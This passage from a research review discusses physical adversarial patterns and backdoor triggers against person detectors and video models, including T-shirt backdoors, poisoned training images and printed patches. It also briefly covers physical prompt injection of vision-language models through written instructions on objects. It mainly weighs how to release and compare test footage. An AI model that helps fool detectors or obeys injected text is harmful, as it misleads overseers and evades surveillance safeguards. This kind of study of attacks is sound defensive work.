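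The printed texture caused the model to misclassify 28% of clips when recognising actions and 32% when predicting the next action, counting only clips it had classified correctly without the attack. Digital versions placed in the same recordings caused errors in 26% and 32%, so printing hardly weakened the attack. In separate digital tests on the same model, plain black and random textures caused errors in only about 3% to 6% of new clips, which suggests that the optimised pattern caused most of the errors.

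The attack depended heavily on how the texture moved through the video. When Xia and colleagues optimised the texture at a fixed position in the image, its average success rate across three models fell from 41% to 7% on new kitchen videos. This agrees with evidence from clothing that an attacker must optimise for movement to get a lasting effect.

A newer model was not necessarily more robust. In the digital kitchen tests, the texture succeeded in 26% of new clips on V-JEPA 2 and 67% on a smaller version of its successor, V-JEPA 2.1. However, the attacker had full access to each model, and the printed tests covered only V-JEPA 2. They also concerned actions, so they do not show whether a printed pattern could make a video model fail to detect a person.

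Physical attacks also work on models that combine images with language. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed written instructions on objects and tested ten such models, with success rates of up to 98% on tasks such as answering questions, planning and navigation. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) used controlled lighting instead. The closest equivalent test for surveillance would be to film the same people with and without the attack and ask the model throughout the video how many people are present and which of them it has seen before.

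## What is lost when test footage is not released, and what can replace it?

When researchers keep their test footage private, nobody else can verify the published success rates, run a newer detector on the same scenes or measure how long each gap in detection lasted. Other teams can still buy or print the same garment and film it themselves, but if their success rate differs from the original, they will have trouble finding out why.

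### What another team can check

| Check | What another team needs | Possible without the footage? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original test | Footage, true boxes, trained model and scoring rule | No |
| Run a new detector or defence on the old scenes | Footage and true boxes | No |
| Score the old results by a different rule | Footage, or the detector's output for every frame | Only with the output |
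| Repeat the physical experiment | The garment, a description of the filming and, for a backdoor, the poisoned images or the model | Yes |

Rerunning a test on the original footage shows whether the published number is right for that footage. It can't show that the attack works elsewhere, because the wearer, place and lighting are the same. Repeating the filming tests that, so it is the better check of a general claim.

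The original footage and a new recording are most useful together. Suppose one team reports that a T-shirt backdoor hides its wearer in 98% of frames. A second team trains its own model on the same poisoned images, films the same shirt and gets 60%. If the attack hides the wearer from the second team's model in 98% of the first team's frames, the new scenes probably explain the gap. If the rate is 60% there too, the gap probably comes from a difference between the models. Without the first team's footage, the second team can't tell these explanations apart.

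Old footage is more useful for testing new backdoors than for testing new printed adversarial patterns. The existing clips can test a new backdoor directly if it uses the same T-shirt as its trigger, but someone would have to paste a new pattern into them with software. Xu and colleagues' footage of a checkerboard shirt would suit this well, because the squares show how the cloth bends. However, a pasted pattern is never printed or filmed, so the result would probably overstate how well the attack works.

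### Why 99% and 64% are not comparable

*Dangerous Cloaking*, the 2022 preprint on the T-shirt backdoor, shows how private footage undermines comparisons between papers. One of its tables compares success rates of 90% to 99% for the backdoor with rates of 17% to 64% for adversarial patches. The preprint acknowledges that the test sets differ and are not public.

The attacks, places and detectors all differ between the two sets of results, and the scoring rules may differ too. The 64%, for example, matches the rate Xu and colleagues reported for their shirt indoors against YOLOv2. Their scoring rule, unlike the backdoor study's, also required the detector to find the bystander.

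The two highest rates in the table differ by 35 points, but either the scene or the detector could account for that gap, so we can't tell from the table how much of it comes from the type of attack. With the same shirt and the same model, the success rate of the first YOLOv3 version of the backdoor varied by more than 40 points between clips. The choice of detector can matter even more, since the poisoned images that worked on the one-stage detectors mostly failed on Faster R-CNN.

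To compare an adversarial shirt fairly with a trigger shirt, researchers would film both on the same people in the same places, then run the same detector designs on all the recordings. They would test the adversarial shirt on the clean version of each detector and the trigger shirt on the backdoored version. Two attacks, two places and two detector designs make eight combinations. Two papers that each test one attack in their own place with their own detector cover only two of the eight, and the attack, place and detector all differ between them.

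Public footage would let researchers fill in some of the missing combinations without new filming. For example, anyone could run both YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 on recordings of the adversarial shirt, which would rule out the detector as an explanation for the difference in results, although the places and wearers would still differ.

The backdoor may really be more reliable, because its attacker tampers with the model itself. That is a good reason to expect a gap, but we can't tell from it how large the gap should be. The 2025 version of the study omits the table and instead compares backdoor studies by features such as whether they used real triggers, showed video and released their data.

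Comparisons between adversarial garments have the same problem. In *3D Invisible Cloak*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) report success rates of 87% on a set of photographs, 100% in static physical tests and 77% in moving ones, and call these results significantly better than existing work. That claim is based on little earlier data, because by their own account one of the two earlier attacks had only 50 physical test images, and the other, the cardboard patch by Thys and colleagues, had no statistical evaluation.

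Xue and colleagues also found a 23-point difference between static and moving tests of their own attack. A garment tested only in static conditions could therefore appear more effective than a better garment filmed on people walking. The detector also sometimes labelled their pattern as a teddy bear or a kite. The researchers treated making a person disappear completely as a separate problem, so their main results may include frames in which the detector still drew a box on the wearer.

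### What researchers have released

In the 2025 version of their study, Ma and colleagues complain that some earlier papers, including one by Qian and colleagues, showed only selected video frames. They add that private data makes it hard for later studies to compare results.

The complaint is only partly fair to Qian and colleagues, who published a separate success rate for each of their nine videos and ran a clean model on the same footage. Readers therefore have more evidence than a few chosen frames. But without the footage, nobody outside the team can verify those rates or measure how long the wearer stayed hidden without interruption.

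Ma and colleagues write that their own 552 poisoned images and 19 annotated test videos are in a public repository, with everyone's face obscured. One student drew the annotation boxes and another checked them. A five-minute demonstration video is also online. It is long enough to include all 19 clips, which total about 3.3 minutes, but viewers can only watch the detection boxes appear and disappear and can't calculate a success rate from that.

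If the repository is complete, another team could use it to check most of the results for the one-stage detectors. The attacker in those tests only supplied images, so the team could use ordinary code to train a detector on the 552 images and the public VOC photographs. The 94% success rate on Faster R-CNN would be harder to check, because the attacker also changed the training procedure. The paper describes those changes but doesn't mention releasing code for them.

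Obscuring faces could also change the results of a rerun. The paper does not report whether the published success rates come from the original or the obscured footage. A detector may find people slightly less often when their faces are obscured, which would make the attack look stronger. The researchers could measure this effect by running a clean detector on both versions and publishing the two miss rates, without releasing the originals.

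The table shows what is available for eight studies. "Listed" means that the paper or its project page describes the material as public, but the files may be incomplete or no longer online.

| Study | Code | Training images | Test recordings | Annotations | Needed to film again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Not mentioned | 552 listed | 19 videos listed | Listed | Shop-bought T-shirt |
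| *TransCAB* | Unclear | Unclear | About 11,350 frames listed | Listed | The same T-shirt |
| Doan and colleagues | Listed | Unclear | 44 videos listed | Unclear | Stickers and a Post-it note |
| Dao and colleagues | Listed | Animals only | Animals only | Animals only | Everyday objects |
| Qian and colleagues | Unclear | Not released | Not released | Not released | T-shirt with a printed picture |
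| Wenger and colleagues, faces | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Everyday accessories |
| Xu and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | File of the printed pattern |
| Zhou and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Pattern files for three garments |

The best evidence that data is really available is that someone else has used it. The study by Doan and colleagues is the clearest case among these eight. Dunnett and colleagues used its road signs to retest several backdoors, which let them count the correct labels that survived.

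*TransCAB* and the 2025 study name different repositories, but much of their footage is probably the same. The 17 main clips of the 2025 study contain about 11,400 frames, close to the 11,350 that *TransCAB* lists. The two canteen clips add about 480 more. Anyone rerunning the 2025 study should therefore check that they have the version with 19 videos.

Dao and colleagues list their code and animal photographs as public, but not their face photographs. The animal collection has 14,081 ordinary photographs and 1,406 of cats with a trigger object, such as a tennis ball. The face collection has 12,675 ordinary photographs and 9,790 with a trigger.

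Other researchers can therefore rerun the attack on cats, but they can't check the more important finding that the same sunglasses worked for some pairs of people and failed for others. Privacy is the most likely reason the faces weren't released.

The 192 walks that Zhou and colleagues filmed would be especially useful for studying persistence, because others could test newer trackers and detectors on them.

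### Reasons to keep footage private

*OpenVeil* (Yang and Hostens, 2026) points out that images of identifiable people are personal data under European data protection law. People who agree to take part in an experiment have not necessarily agreed to appear in a public dataset. The volunteers in *TransCAB* agreed to let their pictures be used only in academic research, a condition that is hard to enforce once anyone can download the files.

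In general, the more natural a crowd test is, the harder its footage is to release, because bystanders may not have consented to take part. In the canteen clips by Ma and colleagues, the other diners did not know about the experiment, so they could not have agreed beforehand. The researchers report that all participants gave informed consent and that faces are obscured in all images, but they do not say whether anyone asked the diners for permission afterwards.

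Releasing test footage mainly poses a risk to the people in it. The footage gives an attacker little help unless it shows an adversarial pattern clearly enough to copy. Misuse is a greater concern with the pattern file itself, which someone could print and try on a camera system. Poisoned images are dangerous only to a company that trains on them, and the blue T-shirt has no effect on an ordinary detector.

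These reasons rarely justify withholding everything. A team worried about misuse can withhold the pattern file and release the footage at a resolution too low for copying the pattern, though this also limits which results others can check. A team worried about privacy can release the pattern without the footage. A team could also lend the printed garment to another laboratory, which could then repeat the physical test without anyone putting the file online.

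Checking the footage is a weaker reason for keeping studies small. In the *OpenVeil* project, a reviewer took a median of 0.6 seconds per frame to check the proposed masks. At that speed, one person could check all of Ma and colleagues' 11,800 frames in about two hours.

### Blurred faces and masked bodies

In *IndoorCrowd*, Nae, Moldoveanu and colleagues (2026) set an example for releasing footage of crowds. They filmed four places on a university campus with formal ethics approval and no sound. At the time of writing, they planned to release 31 videos "after acceptance", with all faces blurred, and to keep the originals private. The licence will allow only non-commercial research and prohibit surveillance and attempts to identify anyone.

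The videos could help to test an attack even though they contain none. They show an average of eight people per frame, and 12 in the busiest place. A tester could run a backdoored detector and a clean one on this footage and compare how often each misses someone. If the backdoored model misses more people, ordinary clothes or objects may be setting off the backdoor. Few attack studies have filmed enough bystanders to measure this.

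The footage from Nae and colleagues is less suitable for measuring persistence because they recorded 25 frames per second but kept only five, to avoid near-identical images. Dropping frames is sensible for training a detector, but releases of attack footage should keep every frame so that brief detections remain visible.

Blurring faces doesn't make people anonymous. In farm footage, Yang and Hostens found that a face detector located a face for only 66 of 172 people, because many were facing away or only partly in view. A blurring tool that relies on face detection would miss the rest. Even when blurring works, friends and colleagues may recognise someone by their body, clothes or surroundings.

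*OpenVeil* covers the whole body with a coarse mosaic instead. One model proposes boxes that may contain a person, a second rejects the false ones, and a human reviewer checks the frames where mistakes are most likely. In 731 test frames, the tool covered all 172 known people and put an unnecessary mosaic on 3.3% of frames.

The count may leave out some misses, because the reviewer labelled the test frames while checking the tool's proposals, and anyone they both missed would not appear in it. Even without that problem, 172 successes are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.7%. The people appeared in only 52 frames, and counting by frame raises that limit to 5.6%.

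Masking people's whole bodies works in the farm videos, where the subject is calves, but it would ruin most attack footage. Covering the wearer hides both the garment and the person the detector should find. Covering only the bystanders would preserve the main result, but nobody could then check whether the detector still found them.

An automatic masking tool has to detect people before it can cover them. A pattern made to hide its wearer from one detector might also work on the tool and leave the wearer uncovered. A human should therefore check every frame of such footage, which is feasible for clips of only a few minutes.

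### Controlled access and results for every frame

Under controlled access, the footage stays with the university and other researchers apply to use it. They might sign an agreement not to copy the files or identify anyone. In a stricter arrangement, they would send their detector to the original team, which would run it on the footage and return the results. Either approach would let researchers test new detectors while keeping the recordings off the internet.

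The main weakness is that someone has to handle requests for years after the project ends. The original team could also refuse a critic's request, so it would be better for an independent data office to decide who gets access. If outsiders only receive scores, they can't check whether the annotations are correct.

A simpler option is to publish the detector's output for every frame, without the images. For each clip, the file would list the frame number, the true boxes, the detector's boxes with their labels and confidence scores, and whether the trigger was visible. It should include low-confidence boxes so that others can test a lower threshold. With 20 boxes per frame and six numbers per box, the 11,800 frames from Ma and colleagues would produce about 1.4 million numbers, which is a small file.

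Such a file would let others apply a different IoU rule, find the longest gap in each clip and estimate how strongly the frames are correlated. They could also run a tracker that uses only boxes, but not one that compares people's appearance.

Readers could tell from the file whether the missed detections in the nine videos by Qian and colleagues formed a few long gaps or many short ones. They could also check whether the success rate for the clip in which the wearer of the blue T-shirt turns a full circle included frames with the bear out of view.

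Teams could publish the same file for the clean model and for the recordings in plain clothes, which would supply the controls that many papers lack.

Nobody can run a new detector on per-frame results or use them to notice that an annotator drew a box in the wrong place. But they pose little privacy risk, since they contain positions and times instead of pictures, and they contain nothing that helps an attacker print a pattern. They are probably the most useful thing a team can publish if it can't release its footage.

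### Public photographs and generated triggers

Another approach avoids filming volunteers. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) searches public collections for photographs that already contain a possible trigger. The researchers wanted to make physical backdoors easier to study, because collecting suitable photographs takes a lot of time and work. They note that physical backdoors resist defences designed for digital triggers.

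According to its project page, *Natural Backdoor Datasets* treats each object category as a point in a network and links two categories that appear together in photographs. The structure of the network shows which objects could serve as triggers and which categories they could affect. For example, if a collection has many pictures of dogs, chairs and bicycles both with and without a ball, the ball might serve as a trigger.

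The researchers applied the method to two large collections, ImageNet and Open Images, and released their code. On Open Images, the models labeled 72% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave the attacker's false label to 68% of photographs with the trigger.

Every team can use the same photographs of real objects, so backdoors and defences can be compared directly. But the study covers only classifiers and still images. The photographs do not follow one object as it moves, turns or passes behind someone, so they can't show whether an attack persists. They also don't test whether a detector fails to draw a box around a person.

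Generated images could fill gaps in public collections. Dao and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Yang and colleagues to create datasets of physical triggers with generative models. Such images would need no volunteers, and every team could test on the same files. They could also show rare combinations, such as the same object in fog and at night.

A generated object may not look like one recorded by a real camera. A backdoor trained on generated images might respond to patterns in those images and fail on the real object, as some backdoors trained on pasted triggers do. Generated images are reasonable for early comparisons of methods, but a claim about physical attacks still needs a test with the real object.

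For adversarial patches, the REAP benchmark provides a similar shared test. Software places each patch on a road sign in a real street photograph and adjusts it to the sign's angle and lighting. The scenes are the same for every patch, so differences in the results come from the patches or the detectors. The benchmark leaves out printing, continuous video and people in patterned clothes, so it is more useful for studying road signs than surveillance.

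### Simulated walks

A simulation can repeat a walk exactly, which no volunteer can do. If researchers release the computer-generated person, the clothes and the camera positions, others can put a new pattern on the same garments and test it on every frame of the same walk. They can also run a control in plain clothes, which the comparison by Zhou and colleagues lacked. The video shows no real person, so there is no privacy problem.

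Large datasets of simulated crowds already exist. Nae and colleagues list MOTSynth, with 1.3 million frames from 768 scenes, and JTA, with 460,000 frames. Both keep the same identity label for each person across frames, so a tester could measure track losses and identity switches. But someone would first have to add the adversarial garment to the simulation. Nae and colleagues also argue that synthetic footage lacks features of real indoor spaces, such as pillars that hide people and sudden changes in crowd density.

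A simulation may also rank detectors in the wrong order. The outfit by Zhou and colleagues worked better against Deformable DETR than against YOLOX in simulation, but worse in real recordings. Someone who relied on the simulation would wrongly choose YOLOX as the safer detector. A team could reduce this risk by filming a few of the simulated walks with real garments and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

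### Patches on a screen

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, designed a test partway between simulation and ordinary filming. They argue that success rates from video frames are not a fair way to compare patches, because the person's pose and clothes, the lighting and the patch's position can all vary. They therefore replaced the person with a life-sized cardboard cut-out and the printed patch with a digital screen.

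The screen showed one patch after another in exactly the same place under constant lighting. A black screen and a patch of random noise served as controls. The researchers took the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged these scores for each patch. They used cut-outs of six celebrities, with the camera 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below.

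The new patches usually lowered the detector's score more than the cardboard pattern by Thys and colleagues. All the trained patches tended to weaken with distance, but the scores sometimes jumped sharply from one distance to the next. The researchers suggest the camera or the surrounding light may be responsible. If results vary this much with a motionless cut-out, a single recording of a walking person is weak evidence that one patch is better than another.

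The setup makes patches easier to compare but leaves out much of what happens to clothing, because a screen does not wrinkle and a cut-out does not swing its arms or turn around. The test also does not measure how long a person stays hidden while walking.

A screen also avoids the colour changes that printing causes. Bagley and colleagues could therefore drop the part of the optimisation that favours printable colours, but the patch that works best on their screen might not work best on paper. Xue and colleagues had made a similar criticism of an earlier attack shown on a tablet. Printing the best few patches and repeating part of the test would show whether the ranking holds.

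Bagley and colleagues also tried their patches on real people, who could not repeat their movements exactly. The researchers warn that the scores for two patches are not directly comparable, even when the frames look alike. Both patches failed to hide the person in most of the positions and rotations shown. This suggests the controlled test is better for ranking patches than for predicting how often one would work in practice.

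A repeatable test only helps if researchers publish the failures too. Bagley and colleagues physically tested their patches against detectors the patches had not been optimised for, but left out the results because they were "not good enough to be reported". The same patches had transferred well to some of those detectors in digital tests, so a reader who sees only the digital results could easily overestimate the threat. Publishing the detector's score for every physical test would have prevented that.
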